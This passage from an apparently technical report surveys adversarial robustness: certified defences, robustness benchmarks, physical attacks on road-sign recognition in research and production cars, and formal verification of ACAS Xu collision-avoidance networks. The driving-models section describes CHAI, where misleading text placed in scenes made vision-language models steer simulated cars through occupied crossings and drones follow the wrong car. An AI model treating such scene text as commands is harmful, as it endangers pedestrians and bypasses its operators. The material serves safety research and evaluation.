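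The proof finds the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that answer correctly on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. With two classes, this classifier is linear, and its boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker shifts the image by a distance *d*, the classifier's share of correct answers drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of *f*, so it applies to a network of any size.

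Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and *f* labels at least 90 percent of the noisy copies "panda", so no other label can exceed 10 percent. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

That covers a change of 163 brightness levels in a single pixel value. But the attacks described above change all 150,528 values at once, and a change of length 0.64 spread evenly over them is only 0.42 of a level each. A change of one level in every value has a length of 1.52. To certify against it at the same σ, *f* would have to classify about 99.9 percent of the noisy copies correctly.

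On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12 percent at a radius of 3, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by just under two levels. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which hides detail in the image, so the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifiers fell from 67 percent at the smaller radius to 44 percent at the larger.

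The guarantee is also statistical, because the method can only estimate the probabilities from samples. Certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds, using 100,000 noisy copies and allowing at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. Classifying an image without certifying it needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but a camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves about 0.03 seconds for each. With so few copies, the classifier also gave no answer for 12 percent of the images, and an attacker can make this happen deliberately.

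The National Academies committee judged that methods for certifying robustness cover only very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. Randomised smoothing is a partial exception on scale, but it too covers only very restricted kinds of change. Exact proofs about a network itself are still feasible only for much smaller networks, such as a collision-avoidance network for aircraft.

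### Robust accuracy in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, a July study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, Bunzel (2026) measured how much ordinary accuracy was lost in making models robust, using all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. Papers on defences usually report a model's ordinary and robust accuracy, but not how well an undefended model would have done. Bunzel compared each model with the best undefended one on the same dataset and with an undefended one of the same or a closely related architecture. The table gives the results for the leaderboard's four tracks, which differ in dataset and permitted change. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

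| Track and permitted change | Models | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Average cost against best undefended model | Average cost against similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
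| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, which are much easier to classify than street scenes. The result is consistent with the National Academies committee's remark that robust accuracy on this benchmark had not risen much above 70 percent. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

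The first accuracy-loss column overstates the loss due to robustness itself, because the best undefended models often have newer architectures or much more training data. The second is the fairer estimate, though for about half the models Bunzel had to use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points and is still largest for CIFAR-100. The feature account would lead one to expect this, because more classes require finer distinctions, and a network has fewer robust features for making them.

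How much the loss of accuracy matters depends on how often attacks occur. The best undefended model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 0.5 percent of ordinary pictures, and the most robust one 6.4 percent. If the undefended model fails on every attacked picture, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7 percent of the pictures. For most safety-critical systems that share is implausibly high. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably prefer the undefended model, but it offers almost no assurance about images close to the ones in the test set. Some robust designs lose less accuracy. MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came within 4.3 points of the best undefended model on CIFAR-10, the smallest gap on that track.

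### Whether larger models and more data solve the problem

Machine learning performance has generally improved with scale, so larger models and datasets might also reduce this weakness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of dataset size. The study compared 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, by measuring how often an alteration turned each model's correct answers into wrong ones.

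A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point drop in failure rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. But large models usually have large training sets, so the figure for data partly reflects model size. When the researchers separated the two effects, the drop for data shrank to 0.46 points, while the drop for size was still 12.5. Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3 percent. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but didn't match it.

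On the simple fitted lines, the failure rate would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, or at about 4 × 10¹⁷ images. Neither number is a forecast, since a failure rate cannot fall below zero and the lines must flatten somewhere. But the number of images shows how little to expect from more data alone. The parameter count might still seem to support the optimists, because 35 billion is not large by current standards.

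Zimmerli and colleagues measured a different hazard from the one described so far. They altered images visibly, with shifted colours, blur, artistic renderings and patterned masks laid over the picture, and did not optimise these changes against a particular network. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work. The dimension calculation explains why success on visible alterations carries over poorly to the worst case. Even on these alterations, a gap remained between people and models. Six volunteers stayed above 93 percent accuracy at every strength of one mask, while at its strongest the best models misread about 13 percent of the images that people recognised.

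Theory also gives a reason to doubt that more ordinary data will help with the worst case. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a simplified problem with two Gaussian classes, in which the vulnerability of the ordinary solution depends entirely on the true distribution of the data. A developer with unlimited examples would learn that distribution perfectly and still have the same vulnerability. Fragile features predict the label, so extra data only helps a network learn them more accurately.

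Scale does help when developers combine it with adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brian Bartoldson and others, who enlarged both the networks and the training set for CIFAR-10 and found that robust accuracy rises with scale but levels off near 90 percent. That would be well above the present record but would still leave about one attacked picture in ten misclassified, while engineers of safety-critical systems speak of one failure in a billion.

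Part of that ceiling comes from the test. People also misidentified some of the pictures that the networks got wrong, because a change within the permitted 8 levels had made the object hard to recognise. The size limit only approximates "a change that should make no difference", and nobody has a formula for that or for "pedestrian".

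## Altered road signs and production cars

The attacks described so far change an image file. Someone trying to mislead a car can change only the scene in front of its camera, and the alteration has to work from many distances and angles and in varying light. It also has to be large enough for the camera to register, so it cannot be invisible. Whether the sensitivity of image classifiers becomes a road hazard depends on how much of it remains under these conditions and on how the rest of the car responds to a misclassification.

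### The stop-sign experiments

The best-known test is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). It used a full-size poster that looked like a slightly faded stop sign, and real stop signs with black and white stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art. The alterations were visible, but most drivers would take them for wear or vandalism.

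The researchers built two classifiers. LISA-CNN was trained on 17 kinds of American sign and labelled 91 percent of ordinary test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and labelled 95.7 percent correctly. For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame of the video. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45 for LISA-CNN and 80 for GTSRB-CNN.

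| Classifier | Alteration of the stop sign | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. They worked in every position 15 feet or more away, which is worse than the reverse because a car has to start braking well before it reaches the sign.

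These tests did not use any car's own software. The phone only recorded the images, and the researchers cropped each one to the sign by hand before classifying it. They also knew all the parameters of both networks. When they later cropped the images at random, keeping most or all of the sign, the abstract stickers still produced the chosen answer 70 percent of the time on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN.

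Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected to the cropping within months. A classifier labels an already cropped picture, but a car needs a detector, which must find the signs in a whole street scene before labelling them. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), they ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's own photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as genuine ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the original test was easier than it seemed. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, and a pattern that works in one position within the box may fail in another.

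They claimed only that nobody had yet shown such an attack on a detector, and they qualified their title with "currently". Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their own method fooled detectors. Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently misled one car's sign reader under real driving conditions.

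### Published attacks on four production cars

An attack's success on one car is weak evidence about cars in general, so Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The attacks targeted the cars' recognition of stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the papers that introduced the attacks. Since 6.67 percent is two in thirty, the attacks must have worked on every run in the other two combinations.

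Part of the explanation lies outside the neural network. Three of the four cars remember a sign once they have recognised it and keep it in memory until they have passed it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an alteration has to work in every frame on the approach, because a single correct reading is enough to store the sign. Suppose that it hides the sign in any one frame with probability *p*, that a different alteration creates a false sign in any one frame with probability *q*, and that the car examines *n* frames. If the frames were independent, the chances of success over the whole approach would be

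$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If frames were independent and a car reacted to a sign it detected in even one frame, an alteration that hides the sign in 85 percent of frames would succeed on about 20 percent of approaches with ten frames, and on fewer than 1 percent with thirty. An alteration that creates a false sign in only 10 percent of frames would succeed on 96 percent of approaches with thirty. Real frames are not independent, since successive images look much alike, so the true figures are less extreme. The asymmetry remains, so the success rate per frame, which the drive-by test measured, can greatly overstate the danger of a hidden sign and understate the danger of a false one.

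*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study with some of the same researchers, tested false signs directly. The team produced pictures that resemble advertising or street art but that a sign-recognition system takes for real signs. They drove cars from two leading brands past these pictures, ten times for each combination of sign and position, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97 percent of runs, the dashboard or central display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" warning. Of 121 volunteers, 21 percent thought such a picture contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for a genuine sign.

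The memory effect also appears in their other measurements. At night, their false stop sign misled a research detector in only 47.8 percent of frames, but they calculate that a system with a memory would have registered it on every approach. How a car would then respond is less certain, because the experimenters on the road watched the display and did not test the brakes. In a driving simulator, their false sign made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs. Older attacks caused no such stops because the simulated car detected the false signs too late to react.

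The reassuring 2025 figure of 28 in 30 is also weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues made only three runs per combination, and three runs without a success are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent. They also drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park. At that speed, a camera that takes 30 images a second would record about 400 frames over the last 30 metres, compared with about 67 at 30 mph, so each car had many more chances to read the sign correctly. As the history of defences showed, a failed attack is evidence only about that attack. The method that produced the false signs that succeeded on 97 percent of runs did not exist when the four cars were tested.

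### Driving models that read

Some developers now build driving systems around vision-language models, which process images and text together and can give reasons for their decisions in ordinary sentences. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) names Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD as examples. It describes their promise in unexpected traffic situations as one of their attractions, but regards printed patches as a major unsolved concern.

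Vision-language models seem to do better against the older kind of attack. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) adapted them to sign recognition, lane centring and vehicle detection. Attacks reduced the accuracy of conventional networks by 33 to 74 percent, but reduced that of the adapted models, which had no adversarial training, by less than 8 percent on average.

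A model that can read text can also be misled by it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put misleading written instructions into scenes for four systems: a drone choosing an emergency landing site, a drone tracking an object, a driving model and a small robotic vehicle. The models treated the text as a command to carry out. According to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*, simulated cars drove over crossings while pedestrians were on them, and drones that should have accompanied a police car followed a civilian car instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the software.

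This fault differs from the one in the stop-sign experiments. The text is large and legible, and a human driver would read it correctly and ignore it. Robustness to small changes would not prevent this fault, because the model recognises the words correctly. All the tests used simulations or model vehicles, and a production car may have safeguards between such a model and the steering.

### Snow, dirt and blur

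Bad weather alters the appearance of road signs more often than vandals who know how to optimise an attack do. The usual test for unintended changes is ImageNet-C, for which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, frost and fog, to ImageNet pictures at five strengths each. They found that newer classifiers made far fewer mistakes than older ones on clean pictures, but lost about as much accuracy when the pictures were corrupted. CURE-TSR applies similar changes to traffic signs, including rain, snow, haze and a dirty lens. The National Academies committee uses stop signs from CURE-TSR to illustrate distribution shift, because a system that has learned from signs in moderate conditions will have difficulty with harsher ones. Neither collection tests faded paint, though CURE-TSR includes images with the colour removed.

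Such tests rarely compare accidental and deliberate changes on the same networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) incidentally provides data for this comparison. The researchers tested four classifiers on German signs altered by light, shadow and printed patches. An optimisation procedure had chosen all three kinds of change to cause errors in a different network, not in any of these four. The researchers also tried simple image operations as defences and recorded how each affected accuracy on unaltered signs. Those figures show how the same classifiers cope with mild degradation that was not designed to cause errors.

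| Condition | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 96.0% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| JPEG compression | 94.2% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Slight blur (median filter) | 91.2% | 90.8% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.0% | 73.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Chosen light | 75.8% | 73.8% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| Chosen shadow | 61.4% | 56.7% | 71.1% | 68.1% |
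| Printed patch | 50.4% | 55.3% | 66.9% | 58.9% |

Compression and slight blur lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points, while the chosen shadows lowered it by 28 to 39, as the earlier comparison of random and worst-case noise would suggest. But resizing the picture and filling in the margin, which leaves the sign legible, lowered the two ResNets' accuracy by about 22 points, slightly more than the chosen light did. This is probably because their training images were mostly tightly cropped signs. The two newer designs, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, lost only three or four points. Some classifiers therefore fail badly on changes that nobody designed. A tester could have found this failure with ordinary images, but the failure under chosen shadows would have been much harder to find that way.

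A defence against one kind of change does not reliably work against another. Adding blur and noise to the training images, a common way to prepare a network for poor conditions, lowered accuracy under shadow attacks by 13 to 23 points. MohajerAnsari and colleagues had more success training classifiers to match signs to written descriptions of features such as shape, border and symbol. This improved accuracy against all three attacks on all four networks, by up to 12.5 points against shadows but only two to five points against patches. Each of the nine other defences they tried made at least one result worse.

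### Safety or security

Mohseni and colleagues class deliberate attacks as a security threat "rather than a design limitation". A practical argument for this view is that a risk estimate needs a frequency. Engineers can work out roughly how often a camera will encounter snow, but they have no comparable figure for sabotage, because the saboteur chooses the time and place and may change methods once a defence appears. Carmakers already have a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, for such threats. Someone could also make cars miss a stop sign by removing it, which nobody would call a defect in the car.

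In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car parts supplier Bosch use the causal model of ISO 21448, in which a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, the component gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In their example, a detector misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch. They treat the patch as only the trigger for a weakness they call brittleness, a tendency to change the answer when the meaning of the scene has not changed. Weather, lighting and sensor noise can also trigger it. Brittleness can also appear in ordinary video, when a detector finds an object in one frame and loses it in the next.

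Some tests use deliberate changes that resemble natural conditions. Mohseni and colleagues mention a benchmark that includes fog arranged by an optimiser to degrade the model's performance the most. The chosen shadows are similar, since a tree or a lamp post might cast one much like them. An engineer who excludes every deliberate change from the safety analysis to rule out sabotage would also discard the evidence from these tests.

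The security camp's best evidence comes from the tests on production cars, where most published attacks had no effect. Much of this resistance apparently comes from the cars' sign memory, but that memory is a design decision, and it works the same way whether stickers or low sun caused the missed frames. It also makes false signs more dangerous, which is best described as a design limitation.

Abrecht and colleagues treat the same tests as a warning against inferring a road hazard directly from a classifier's error rate. In the terms of ISO 21448, a detector can give wrong outputs in most frames without causing the vehicle to behave dangerously. Neither study of production cars tested whether dirt, snow or fading causes the same errors as the altered signs, so the claim of a shared fault still rests on research networks. Driving the same cars past worn and dirty signs would test that claim.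 Speed limit signs would be the place to start, because a car that remembers signs can store the wrong limit after misreading a single frame.

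## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with a written specification

Engineers can state in feet and degrees when another aircraft is dangerously close, whereas nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. A network whose inputs are quantities such as distance and angle can therefore have a written specification, and software can try to prove that the network meets it. The standard example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

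### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is one of a family of systems meant to replace the collision-avoidance equipment that large commercial aircraft must carry today. Once a second, its horizontal logic uses seven quantities to select one of five advisories for the aircraft it protects (the ownship) in response to a nearby aircraft (the intruder). "Clear of conflict" means that no action is needed. The others are a weak left or right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn, at 3 degrees per second.

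| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| $v_{own}$ | Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| $v_{int}$ | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
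| τ | Time until the two are no longer separated vertically | Nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds |
| $a_{prev}$ | Previous advisory | Five values |

The designers had a computer work out the rules instead of writing them by hand. They described an encounter as a sequence of states with probabilities of moving from one to the next, and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. The computer then calculated a score for each advisory in each state. The resulting table had 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, and took up more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers had thinned it by a factor of 180. Aircraft computers are often old because getting new hardware approved is slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the practical limit at about 120 megabytes.

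Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the table. Their first loss function measured only how far the network's scores were from the table's. The scores were accurate, but when the table advised a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72 to 74 percent of the time. The best and second-best scores are often nearly equal, so a small error can change which advisory ranks first. A loss function that penalised errors more heavily when they could change the ranking raised agreement to between 90 and 94 percent. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the resulting network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.55 for the table. They attribute this to the network's smooth transitions between states, whereas the table jumps to the nearest entry.

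The large network was 50 times slower than the table, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory. Only one runs at a time. In the version that later researchers analysed, each network takes the five remaining quantities as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units, and produces five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, and the 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

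### Properties in feet and radians

The table defines the intended answer at 120 million points. The networks also give answers everywhere between those points, and simulated encounters only sample them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote ten properties that should hold for every input in a stated region. The third says that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must not answer "clear of conflict" (COC). Writing $s_a$ for the score of advisory *a*:

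$$\left.\begin{aligned}&1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le 0.06,\quad \psi\ge 3.10\\ &v_{own}\ge 980,\quad v_{int}\ge 960\end{aligned}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; s_{COC}>\min_a s_a$$

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a ψ close to π means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The eighth property concerns the network for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left" (WL). If the intruder is behind the ownship and flying almost parallel to it, and both are fast, the network should either continue the weak left turn or declare the conflict over:

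$$\left.\begin{aligned}&-\pi\le\theta\le-0.75\pi,\quad |\psi|\le0.1\\ &v_{own}\ge600,\quad v_{int}\ge600\end{aligned}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\;\min(s_{COC},s_{WL})\le\min(s_{WR},s_{SL},s_{SR})$$

WR, SL and SR stand for the other three turns. A reviewer can trace each inequality to a physical quantity and each property to a hazard, as with the airbag's threshold. The 13,000 parameters remain unreadable, but a proof about the outputs does not require reading them.

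### How a proof works

Each hidden unit sums its weighted inputs and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is therefore either on or off, and it is linear in both states. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a set of linear equations, for which efficient methods have existed since the 1940s. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations, which for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

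A network with one input and two such units shows how a verifier avoids most of them. Let

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad 0\le x\le 2$$

and suppose the specification requires *y* to stay between 0 and 1. The quickest check is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0. The resulting range of −1 to 2 is correct but too wide to prove the property. Its lower end combines a first term of 0, which requires *x* = 0, with a second term of 1, which requires *x* = 2.

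Splitting the range at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on, gives two linear cases:

$$0\le x\le1:\;\; y=x-0=x \qquad\qquad 1\le x\le2:\;\; y=x-(x-1)=1$$

In the first case *y* ranges from 0 to 1, and in the second it is always 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. Two units have four on-off combinations, but the proof needed only two cases because *x* is never negative, so the first unit is never off. If the specification had required *y* to stay below 0.9, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 1.

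Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the property is false, and if it rules out every case, the property is proved. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then repairing them. The program splits the problem into two cases, with a unit "on" or "off", only after that unit has needed five repairs. Each split also narrows the possible ranges of other units, so the program could often resolve all the units after splitting on about a tenth of them. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved three and two leading general-purpose logic solvers solved none.

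No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a classic problem in which someone must choose true or false for many variables so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", comes out true. Katz and colleagues showed that ReLU units can imitate such a puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause with the terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes

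$$1-\text{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

which equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds up all the clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes this sum equal to the number of clauses. The inputs must also be kept from taking values between 0 and 1. The expression in the published proof lets values in the middle through, but the gap is easy to close, for instance by requiring *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) to be zero, which between 0 and 1 happens only at the two ends. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would thus also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

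### What held and what failed

The running times below are totals over all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23.0 |
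| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
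| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 27.7 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

Over about ten days of computing, the program produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and left five cases unresolved. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

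Property 2 failed on nearly every network, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The written property did not account for this bias. A specification can therefore be wrong, and trying to prove that a network meets it is a good way to find out. But an engineer who relaxes a property after seeing the network violate it needs a reason independent of the network's behaviour.

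Reluplex also proved for several inputs that no change up to a given size could alter the advisory. Unlike the statistical certificates from randomised smoothing, these proofs apply to the network itself and involve no sampling. Rounding in the program's calculations could still produce a false proof, but this is unlikely because the program measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large.

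### From single advisories to whole encounters

Property 3 held on all 42 networks, but this is little evidence that the system prevents collisions. The two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship about 20 feet sideways in that time. Avoiding a collision therefore depends on the advice the system gave during the preceding minute, whereas each of the ten properties concerns one output at one moment.

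Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed entire encounters, including how the aircraft moves in response to each advisory and what the networks advise next. All their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that obeys advisories at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead at constant speed.

Their method works backward from collisions. They divided all situations in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other into 1,267,200 groups, by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advisory that leads there, then repeated the step. If no possible earlier states remain, no encounter ends in that group. If the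 chain reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the system can fail. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network. A proof therefore covers only the rounded system, but a suspected collision can be replayed on the original one.

The original system allowed collisions, and finding them usually took less than a minute of computing. In one, the intruder came into range about 60,000 feet away and the system immediately ordered a turn, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way. Each advisory was sensible, but the system's range was too short.

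In a worse case, an ownship flying at 114 feet per second (78 mph) had already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The system ordered a right turn, kept the ownship turning for most of the next 54 seconds and brought it to within 254 feet of the intruder. Without the system there would have been no collision. None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter. Nine exclude it by their conditions on speed or heading. Property 7 allows every speed and heading but covers only the network for a large vertical separation, and these aircraft were at the same altitude.

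A third collision probably stems from how the designers encoded θ, the direction to the intruder. When the intruder is directly behind the ownship, θ can be either π or −π, which are at opposite ends of the scale. As the intruder crossed directly behind the ownship, the advisory jumped from "weak left" to "strong right", and the two aircraft collided a few seconds later.

Most of these cases involve a slow ownship and a much faster intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. For comparison, they ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million, as many as the developers had used for the first network. A batch produced 17 collisions on average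 when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but most batches produced none when the altitude difference was changing.

The networks come from an early prototype, and a drone rarely meets an aircraft flying at almost the speed of sound. The system's developers also judged it by the total number of collisions, which can fall even if the system causes a few new ones. But the analysis found new collisions that neither the ten properties nor the average over simulated encounters had revealed.

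### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their programs every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July contest, in which 13 tools competed on 3,618 instances, each a network with a property and a time limit. Some instances still use the ACAS Xu properties. In 2017, proving property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds.

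Much of the progress comes from better bounds. The leading tools enclose each ReLU between two straight lines, which preserves its dependence on the input. In the toy network, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between *x* − 1 and *x*/2 over the whole range, so

$$\frac{x}{2}\;\le\; x-\text{ReLU}(x-1)\;\le\; 1$$

and *y* is between 0 and 1 without any splitting. The choice of line matters. Zero is also a valid lower bound for ReLU(*x* − 1), but it would only show that *y* is at most 2. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of such lines automatically, runs the calculation on graphics processors and splits cases only where the bounds remain too loose. The runner-up, vibecheck, comes from a team that includes Bak, who had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

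The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since some of the questions about that classifier allow only a single pixel to change. Six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained specially to be easy to verify give a better indication. With 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 percent of 60,000 checks, and on 14 percent for the hardest network. One of the classifiers labels 57 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 35 percent of the pictures that the answer stays the same under changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard withstands all known attacks of that size on 75 percent of pictures, but without a proof.

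Verifiers also have bugs, and a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer but gains only 10 for a right one. The organisers include networks with hidden counterexamples and 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks, whose answers they already know. In 2026 they also tightened the rules for counterexamples because, with rounding, one tool could prove a property and another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct.

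### Why nobody can write the property for a picture

Faster verifiers do not help when there is no specification to check the network against. A car detector should report a car for every image that contains one. The network's output is easy to specify, but specifying the images requires a formula that picks out, from all possible settings of 150,528 pixel values, those that show a car. Such a formula would itself be a perfect car detector, and engineers who had one would use it instead of the network.

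What researchers prove about image networks is therefore nearly always robustness around a given picture $x_0$:

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; h(x)=h(x_0)$$

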